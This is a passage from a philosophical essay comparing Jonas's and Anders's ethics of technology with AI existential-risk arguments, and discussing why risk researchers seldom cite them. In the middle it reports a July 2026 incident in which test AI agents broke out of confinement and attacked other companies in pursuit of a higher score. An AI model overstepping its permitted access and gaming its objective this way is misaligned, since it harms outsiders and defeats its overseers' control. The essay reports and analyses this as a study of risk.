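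The *Statement* places the burden of proof much as Jonas did in the moratorium he suggested in 1987. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for much less. It wants the means of slowing development to be available, but development would continue until somebody shows that it is time to use them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that it will be too late to build these mechanisms once they are urgently needed. Jonas would have agreed, and would probably have added that companies seldom slow down once they are used to moving fast.

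Jonas attributed momentum to what people have already done, such as building factories and forming habits. The usual explanation in AI is rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off. This supports Jonas's view that only a common authority can enforce restraint. It also helps explain why the only one of Amodei's proposals that Anthropic committed to on its own was the use of outside evaluators, which does not require it to fall behind anyone.

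But the dilemma exists only if the winner of the race gains something. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, nobody gains by building it first. Companies that believed this could stop racing once they were confident that the others believed it too. So the rivalry depends partly on the companies doubting this forecast. It also doesn't prevent every pause. According to Axios, OpenAI interrupted its own training after the July break-in.

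"Failure of imagination" usually means different things in the two literatures. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that people cannot predict how a superintelligence would win. They compare this with playing chess against a much stronger program, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will decide the game. Anders was concerned with people who know what a bomb does but feel nothing.

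In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In July 2026 he called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". This is a clear example of the gap Anders described between knowing and feeling. An incident of ordinary size, with identifiable victims, finally moved Altman, as Anders would have predicted. Jonas was counting on this kind of reaction when he hoped that smaller disasters would teach people caution.

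Anders wanted workers to refuse to make things that could end humanity. He would have pressed the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* on why they asked their government for help while most of them kept their jobs. They could reply that if they resigned, less careful people would replace them, as in effect happened when Rotblat left the bomb project. But 1,324 people, including a chief scientist, are harder to replace than one physicist.

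### Systems that act on their own

The greatest difference is that nuclear bombs, factories and drugs do nothing until someone uses them, so preventing nuclear war means restraining people. Preventing the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe also requires restraining the AI itself, which may work against the people trying to restrain it.

The July break-in is hard to fit into Jonas's distinction between an animal's own purposes and the purposes people give a device. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack other companies, but the attack was not a random malfunction, because it served an aim set by the test, a higher score. Jonas could say that the aim was human and only the means were unexpected. That describes this incident fairly, but it becomes less informative as a system chooses more of the means itself. A torpedo that chose its own targets to improve its hit rate would still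 want nothing, but its builders could no longer predict which ships it would sink.

Jonas thought responsibility should grow with power. AI complicates this because when a company releases a system whose actions it cannot predict, its power over other people grows but its control does not. Jonas's principle most obviously implies that the company is responsible for everything the system does, since it was free not to release it. Anders would have worried instead that, with several hundred engineers each contributing one component, nobody would feel responsible for the outcome.

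### Probabilities and promised benefits

People who write about AI risk use probabilities far more than Jonas did. Druzin and colleagues observe that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, but that figure comes from a different survey, in which nearly half of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction and the median answer was 5 percent.

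Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events and no accepted theory to base them on. Jonas would have agreed that the risk is unknown, but he thought ignorance about a possible end of humanity was itself a reason to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI built with present methods will almost certainly kill everyone, so their case for caution depends on neither numerical estimates nor Jonas's rule.

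The benefits that AI companies promise are also larger than anything Jonas had to weigh. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei suggested that AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years, including reliable treatment of most diseases. The investor Marc Andreessen called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" in a 2023 manifesto and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths. He also claimed that the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, though the German law that helped establish it dealt with air pollution and noise.

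In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom compared developing superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die, most of them from age-related diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He concluded that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if only the interests of living people count. Jonas had used nearly the same comparison, in his example of the patient and the dangerous cure, to reach the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is about whether the patient is each living person, who has a fatal condition, or humanity as a whole, which may not have one.

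AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, for instance by speeding up the development of vaccines against an engineered virus. Under Jonas's rule, this is the only promise of AI that deserves serious weight, because it concerns survival rather than improvement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10 percent, and his figures for all other causes add up to about 9 percent. On those estimates, even an AI system that removed every other danger would not quite make up for the risk of building it.

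A delay is easier to justify than a permanent ban. If the other 9 percent is spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years exposes humanity to about 0.9 percentage points of it. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk from 10 percent to below about 9. Ord acknowledges that his figures are personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor would give them no weight. Still, they show that someone who wants to hurry for safety's sake has to claim that a decade of further research would hardly make AI safer.

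### Surpassing human nature

Some people hope that AI will change human beings or replace them. Amodei thought the progress he described might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Altman wrote in a 2017 essay that a merger of people and machines was probably the best outcome available. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

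Jonas would have rejected Sutton's proposal, and his critique of cybernetics helps to explain why. Machines might carry on science and industry after people had gone, but if nothing mattered to them, nobody would be left to take responsibility for anything. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is more permissive, because "Earth-originating intelligent life" could include machines. A future in which worthy artificial minds replaced humanity might therefore not count as a catastrophe. Jonas would have considered it as complete a loss as a nuclear war. His view depends on the claim that only a living body with needs can have purposes. That claim has defenders in cognitive science, notably Evan Thompson, but nobody has proved it.

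A longer life or a better memory is less clearly a loss, since people who had them could still answer for what they did. Even so, Jonas would have been uneasy about some of his apparent allies, because he feared human enhancement as well as AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development but favour making people more intelligent, possibly by biological means, so that those people can solve the problem of controlling AI.

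Anders had a different explanation for the wish to surpass human nature. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019), he traced it to Promethean shame, in particular the shame of having been born rather than made. This may be true of some people who want to upload or upgrade themselves, but it is an unfair account of someone who wants to live to 150 because she likes being alive.

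### Jonas's rule applied to the *Statement*

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a good test of Jonas's rule because its signers propose a definite policy. If the warnings are right, humanity's existence is at stake, so the rule applies. It also requires the bad forecast to be credible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the disaster would happen, a more specific account than Jonas's critics are usually given. Independent specialists disagree about several steps, especially whether greater intelligence would give a system the power to defeat everyone else. The July break-in makes it more believable that systems can escape confinement and harm outsiders in pursuit of a goal, which is one of those steps. It provides little evidence about whether they could overcome all of humanity. The evidence is probably enough to make the forecast well-founded in Jonas's sense, though not enough to make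 it likely.

Jonas allowed people to risk everything only to avert a supreme evil. Curing diseases and ending poverty would not meet that standard for humanity as a whole, however unfair this seems to the sick. Someone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to show that humanity is in comparable danger without it. Ord's figures do not support that claim, particularly if the ban is temporary.

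So Jonas's rule supports the ban and would make the conditions for lifting it stricter. Public buy-in could not be enough, because Jonas denied that humanity may consent to its own end. A scientific consensus that developers can control the system would remove the threat to humanity's existence, but Jonas also wanted to protect humanity's essence. He would have asked what people would still decide for themselves once a perfectly obedient superintelligence made better decisions about everything. His rule therefore adds a third condition to the *Statement*'s two, that people must remain able to take responsibility for their own affairs. MacArthur's electric brain would have failed this condition even though it was under complete control.

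The rule would leave most existing AI alone, because translation programs and systems that read X-rays do not put humanity at stake. But the ban would require governments to define the dangerous kind of development in advance, probably by computing power, and to inspect large data centres and chip factories. These inspections would be closer to inspecting nuclear reactors than to watching everybody. The limit of eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would apply much more widely, including to university laboratories and small companies, and would become harder to enforce as ordinary chips improved.

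### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast behind the case for caution. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and users have to reorganise their work. Factories took about forty years to do this with electric power. Safety rules slow adoption further in places such as hospitals and power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so its faults should appear while they are still easy to correct.

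They do not think that competition always makes companies reckless. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California after an accident in 2023 and later closed its taxi business. They conclude that governments should prepare for many kinds of failure, for example by strengthening defences against hacking, rather than try to stop AI from spreading. They argue that restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies to prevent an unlikely disaster would make more ordinary disasters worse, because it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards.

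The July break-in counts against part of this. Nobody had decided that OpenAI's agents were reliable enough to use the open internet. The agents obtained access without permission, and other companies suffered the damage. The example of Cruise is reassuring mainly because the company that took the risk also bore the consequences. But Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly describe the break-in as a familiar kind of security failure, which OpenAI discovered, disclosed and responded to before anything irreparable happened. It does not show whether people will go on correcting such failures or eventually meet one they cannot correct.

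Jonas's rule cannot decide this either, because it applies only once people accept that the bad forecast is credible. Narayanan and Kapoor share his concern about technological steps too large to correct, and they are confident about AI largely because they expect its steps to stay small and slow. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If that work speeds up and people are no longer involved, faults may not appear while they are still easy to correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their best reasons for confidence.

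## Why existential-risk researchers seldom cite Anders and Jonas

Many of the warnings about AI come from the field that Bostrom founded, whose researchers seldom mention Anders or Jonas. *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper by Bostrom that gave the subject its name, cites neither of them in its 104 references.

### What the founder was reading

Bostrom wrote or co-wrote fifteen of those references, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight. Many of the rest deal with nanotechnology, cosmology or artificial intelligence. Only about six other philosophers appear, among them David Lewis, John Rawls and Arthur Schopenhauer. On nuclear war, the list has Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. It also has two works on the precautionary principle, as well as *Brave New World*, which Jonas had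 used to illustrate what people can learn from an imagined future.

The founding paper's reference list omits Anders and Jonas, but one list cannot show what a whole field cites, so the wider pattern is only probable. A full count would also have to cover Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), Bostrom's 2013 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Nobody seems to have published such a count.

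Hecker surveyed the field's writings in 2018 and found that the researchers showed hardly any interest in history or political theory. Hecker thought this was why they believed they were "virtually alone with their concerns". Of the two remarks Hecker offers as evidence, Bostrom's is the weaker, because he was counting only the books of "recent years" and so didn't rule out older ones. Rees's claim about a small community of serious thinkers is hard to reconcile with the sales of Jonas's book or of Anders's letters to Eatherly.

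The neglect was also mutual. In political science, Hecker found only two scholars who had referred to existential-risk research, both in passing.

### Historians, critics and a German contest

The main exceptions are historians. Émile Torres, a former contributor to the field who became one of its harshest critics, discusses both men in *Human Extinction* (2023). Thomas Moynihan, who worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, wrote an earlier history, *X-Risk* (2020). He says in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* that he had found hundreds of books on the history of the apocalypse and Judgement Day, but none on the history of human extinction. Until his book appeared, researchers had no obvious guide to what earlier writers had thought about extinction.

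Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction to long before the atomic bomb. By the 1770s, people were using probability theory to calculate the odds of a comet hitting the Earth, though they thought the danger remote. He also insists that extinction is different from the end foretold in religious prophecies. Believers expected that end to reveal the moral meaning of history, whereas extinction would leave a universe in which nothing had moral meaning for anyone. Anders had made almost the same distinction when he wrote of an apocalypse without a kingdom.

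Critics of the field have made more direct use of Jonas. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), treats him as an ally against transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. They read Jonas as saying that living people owe later generations a future with human beings in it, but not perfection or "astronomical" benefits, and they quote his remark that "only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible". Jonas wanted people to inhabit the Earth "through all future time", but Schuster and Woods suggest that political theorists might do better with a shorter span, such as a hundred thousand years.

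Jonas also came up when members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, held a contest to find a German word for longtermism and somebody proposed one of his terms. One commenter had read his book at school, found it very useful and thought more people should know about him, but opposed the proposal because Jonas lacked the "optimising mindset". The commenter wrote that Jonas wanted to ensure that future people could exist and have acceptable lives, while longtermists want those lives to be as good as possible. The commenter also disliked a term from Dieter Birnbacher, a German utilitarian who has written on duties to future generations, because it might make people think that all longtermists are utilitarians.

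This is only one comment, but it shows that some German-speaking members of the movement knew Jonas's work, respected it and thought it was about something slightly different.

### Language

English-speaking researchers seldom cite Anders partly because they could not read his books. The first volume of his main work had no English translation until 2025, and Hecker had to translate passages of Anders for a Cambridge dissertation in 2018.

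But a determined reader could have found Anders's main ideas much earlier, in "Reflections on the H Bomb" (1956) or *Burning Conscience* (1962). Those texts lack the long argument behind the ideas, so a philosopher who came across them might well have taken him for a campaigner.

Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* has been available in English since 1984, the year Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was published, so language does not explain why existential-risk researchers seldom cite him.

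The new translation of Anders is a test of whether language was the main reason existential-risk researchers seldom cited him. If they begin to discuss him in the next few years, it probably was.

### Different words for the same danger

Differences in terminology probably mattered more than the language barrier. Ord observes in *The Precipice* (2020) that people in the twentieth century discussed these questions "under the banner of nuclear war". Philosophers called the subject "nuclear ethics", and discussion faded when the Cold War ended. Someone who returned to the subject ten years later under a new name would not have found the old books by searching for that name.

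In *Endgame Philosophy*, another chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods cite Bostrom's complaint in 2013 that Scopus, a database of academic papers, contained 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". They repeated his search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on "human extinction". They then searched JSTOR, which covers much more of the humanities, and "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. Passing mentions surely inflate that number, since it exceeds even the 43,926 results for "genocide". But "existential risk" returned little more than a hundred results in either database. A researcher who relied on that phrase would have missed nearly everything written on the subject before 2002, including Jonas's address of 1972.

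This explanation fits both men. It also needs no assumptions about anyone's motives, which is a point in its favour.

Bostrom also had a particular reason to pass over writers on the bomb. In the 2002 paper he called reducing the risk of nuclear war a well-recognised priority with a "vast literature on the related strategic and political issues", to which he had nothing to add. He wanted to draw attention to neglected dangers, such as microscopic self-replicating machines. This was a sensible reason to leave out work on missiles and treaties, but Anders's essays are mostly about conscience and imagination, and they would apply just as well to any newer technology that could kill everyone.

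### Training and method

Many philosophers who study existential risk have a background in analytic philosophy, which prizes explicit premises and exact definitions, and they often work with decision theorists, who want probabilities. Anders and Jonas, however, learned philosophy from Husserl and Heidegger. Anders also exaggerated on purpose and told fables, so his work doesn't help readers estimate how likely nuclear war is.

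Other researchers came from outside philosophy and drew on the literature they already knew. *Literature on GCR*, a reading list on the Global Catastrophic Risks website, includes an article from the actuarial magazine *Contingencies* and another on systems-based risk analysis.

Schuster and Woods reject the division between analytic and continental philosophy as an explanation. They argue that people who set up an explicitly interdisciplinary project and put "existential" in its name should have been curious about existential philosophy. They found no essay or interview in which anyone in the field discussed what the word means. Their criticism is fair, but the division may still explain the neglect even if it doesn't excuse it. Hecker suggests a more forgiving reason, that the field's aims are practical. People who want to persuade a government to fund vaccine research have little use for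 a history of the idea of humanity.

Bostrom did cite Schopenhauer, the one German philosopher among his sources who was neither analytic nor practical. Schopenhauer appears in Bostrom's list right after the website of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters want people to stop having children. Presumably Bostrom wanted an example of someone who would not mind the end of humanity, and could use Schopenhauer without agreeing with his metaphysics.

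Researchers' training is a better explanation for their neglect of Anders than for their neglect of Jonas. Jonas based his ethics on a theory of metabolism that few analytic philosophers would accept, but he also argued about wagers, stakes and conflicting forecasts. A decision theorist can restate his rule in a few lines and test it against maximin.

### A limit or a maximum

The commenter on the German contest thought Jonas and longtermists disagreed about ethics. Jonas set a limit on what people may do, while many longtermists want to produce as much value as they can. This difference is real, but it explains less than it seems to about why existential-risk researchers seldom cite Jonas.

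Bostrom described his maxipok rule as "a kind of satisficing rule", one that looks for a good enough outcome instead of the best. Under maxipok, any future that avoids existential catastrophe counts as okay. The rule is therefore closer to Jonas than to the optimising mindset, although Bostrom and Jonas disagreed about which futures are good enough.

Existential-risk researchers do cite some thinkers who reject maximising. In *The Precipice*, Ord appeals to Edmund Burke, who was certainly not a utilitarian, for the idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those yet to be born. Ord wanted to show that people with very different moral views have reason to protect humanity's future, and citing Jonas would have helped him do so. Jonas's ethics may have made him less attractive to utilitarians, but it was no reason to leave him out. Disagreement over maximising hardly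 explains why researchers seldom cite Anders, since he never proposed a theory of value that anyone could contrast with it.

### Jonas as an opponent

The two men's attitude to technology explains this more convincingly. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his 2002 paper appeared in a journal previously called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He sorted existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is sudden extinction. A crunch, as Schuster and Woods describe it, is a future in which civilisation is stunted and humans never become transhuman. If people decided to remain as they are and lived contentedly for a million years, Bostrom might therefore count this as an existential catastrophe, while Jonas might have called it a success.

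Hostility to technology did not by itself stop Bostrom from citing an author. He cited "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy urged people to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He also thanked Joy for discussing the subject with him. Joy's advice is similar to Jonas's, but Joy described specific machines that Bostrom also feared.

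Bostrom also knew of Jonas, at least soon afterwards. In a later essay defending human enhancement, he quoted Jonas's warning that people who redesign human genes would hold power over their defenceless descendants. Bostrom answered that the descendants would presumably have better technology and could undo any change they disliked. This is a good answer if they dislike the change, but it does not address Jonas's greater fear, that redesigned people might be content with what their ancestors had done to them.

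The exchange suggests that Bostrom thought of Jonas as a writer on bioethics, which was much of Jonas's reputation in English. In 1968 Jonas opposed a Harvard committee's proposal to treat irreversible coma as death, and his essay on medical experiments became a standard text. His most prominent American admirer, Leon Kass, chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 and argued against cloning and radical life extension. Transhumanists of that time would have come across Jonas's name mainly among their opponents. This may have made some researchers less willing to cite him on extinction, but that is conjecture, because nobody in the field has said so.

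Anders had no such reputation in bioethics, so this cannot explain his neglect. English-speaking readers who had heard of him at all probably knew him as Eatherly's correspondent or Arendt's first husband.

### Ancestors nearer home

Existential-risk researchers do name forerunners. A typical account, in *The New York Review of Books*, starts with the atomic bomb and goes on to the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, which warned of "universal death". Russell also told Einstein in a letter that biological warfare would eventually pose the same threat. The account then turns to Jonathan Schell, who expanded his 1982 *New Yorker* articles on nuclear war into a book, *The Fate of the Earth*. Philosophers usually add Parfit, for his comparison of a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone.

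Bostrom's 2002 reference list omits Russell, Schell and Parfit as well as Anders and Jonas. He did not choose the first three over the other two at the start, because he cited hardly any forerunners. Researchers adopted them later, once they wanted a history, and they chose people who were close at hand. Parfit spent his career at Oxford, where Bostrom founded his institute, and helped supervise Ord's doctorate. Russell was one of the most famous philosophers in the English-speaking world, and Schell had written a bestseller.

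The field's acknowledged sources are connected to Anders and Jonas through Hannah Arendt, who had been married to Anders and was a lifelong friend of Jonas. Schell relied heavily on Arendt, particularly on her idea of a common world that people inherit and pass on. Existential-risk researchers who learned from Schell that extinction would destroy this common world were therefore learning indirectly from Arendt.

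No single explanation accounts for the neglect of both men. The field's new vocabulary and its preference for closer predecessors apply to both, and are probably the most important reasons. Differences in training also apply to both, but explain the neglect of Anders better. Late translation applies only to Anders, and the dispute over enhancement mostly to Jonas. Both men differ ethically from existential-risk researchers, but those researchers have used other writers who rejected maximising.

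### Rediscovery or borrowing

Some of the resemblances are close enough to raise a suspicion that later researchers took ideas from Anders or Jonas without saying so. In 2002 Bostrom remarked that existential risks do not yet cause suffering "in any living creature", so people who work to reduce them get little of the satisfaction that other good causes provide. He suggested changing public attitudes so that they would get more credit. Decades earlier, Anders had noticed that people do not suffer from the nuclear danger in advance, and he too wanted to change public attitudes.

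Bostrom's diagnosis is nearly identical to Anders's, and their remedies are related, although Bostrom relied on praise and Anders on a taboo. Yet nothing suggests that Bostrom had read Anders. He was thinking about incentives, and in the same passage he cited an essay in which Hanson explained that people give so much medical care to show that they care. Someone who starts from incentives can reach Anders's conclusion without reading him.

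Evidence of borrowing would have to be more specific, such as an unusual example, a distinctive term or a letter. Nobody seems to have found evidence for Bostrom or Ord comparable to the letters between Jonas and Anders.

Moynihan offers a reason to expect rediscovery. In an interview about his book, he spoke of an "imperative behind all imperatives", which is to preserve beings who can follow a moral argument, since no other duty could be carried out without them. Jonas said very nearly the same thing about the capacity for responsibility in his late lecture. Moynihan thought that anyone who takes ethics seriously must eventually recognise this duty, by whatever route, though most great moral philosophers never mentioned it. Once a weapon existed that might kill everybody, several people could easily have had the same thought independently.

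Researchers do nothing wrong by rediscovering an idea independently, but claims of novelty become harder to excuse as time passes. A researcher who wrote today that nobody had considered the ethics of extinction before Parfit would be ignoring both Torres's history and Jonas's book.

### What the field lost

The greatest loss was probably a longer argument about what humanity is supposed to preserve. Hecker objects that researchers want to save humanity but think in a way that cannot make sense of the concept. This is too strong, since they can say that they mean the human species, or all intelligent beings that descend from it. But the field began without a settled choice between the two, and someone who had argued with Jonas's work in 2002 would have had to make one.

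Anders would have challenged the tone of Bostrom's 2002 paper, which says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected, but Schuster and Woods still find the passage callous and argue that the definition of existential risk leads researchers to neglect genocide. The phrase is callous, but the definition is easier to defend. People can study extinction separately without believing that smaller atrocities matter less, and genocide has a large scholarly literature of its own, with 7,166 papers found in the March 2020 search.

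This separation of subjects hides Anders's point that the same division of labour lay behind Auschwitz and Hiroshima and could end humanity without anyone intending it. Bostrom sorts dangers by their outcomes, so his lists include little about the employees who might contribute to them. The field drew part of its money from technology entrepreneurs, and it could have benefited from an early, blunt critic who asked what everyone's work was for.

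### What the field did better alone

In other respects, not knowing the two men's work did the researchers little harm and may even have helped. They learned about the limits of feeling from experiments on scope insensitivity, which are better evidence than Anders's observations. They could say that extinction would be bad without first defending a metaphysics of living nature. They also considered dangers that neither man took much interest in, such as asteroids, natural pandemics and accidents in physics laboratories.

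Existential-risk researchers were far more practical than Anders and Jonas. Bostrom recommended more money for mapping near-Earth asteroids, better monitoring of epidemics, stocks of antidotes and emergency quarantine drills. He pointed out that most of these would be worth paying for anyway, because they would also limit smaller disasters. Jonas's rule identifies gambles that a government should refuse, but it doesn't include a similar list of measures to take.

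Bostrom also proposed a public watchdog with the authority to commission independent reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they took place. At the time, he wrote, such reviews happened case by case and often depended on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. The watchdog would have filled a gap in Jonas's theory, at least for physics, because Jonas never explained who should decide which forecasts of disaster are well founded.

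The search for asteroids shows what this approach can achieve. By about 2011, NASA had found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of these was on course to hit the Earth within the next century. Astronomers had started the search before Bostrom wrote about it, so existential-risk researchers cannot take the credit. But he saw it as a model, because it replaced a vague fear with a measured and much smaller risk.
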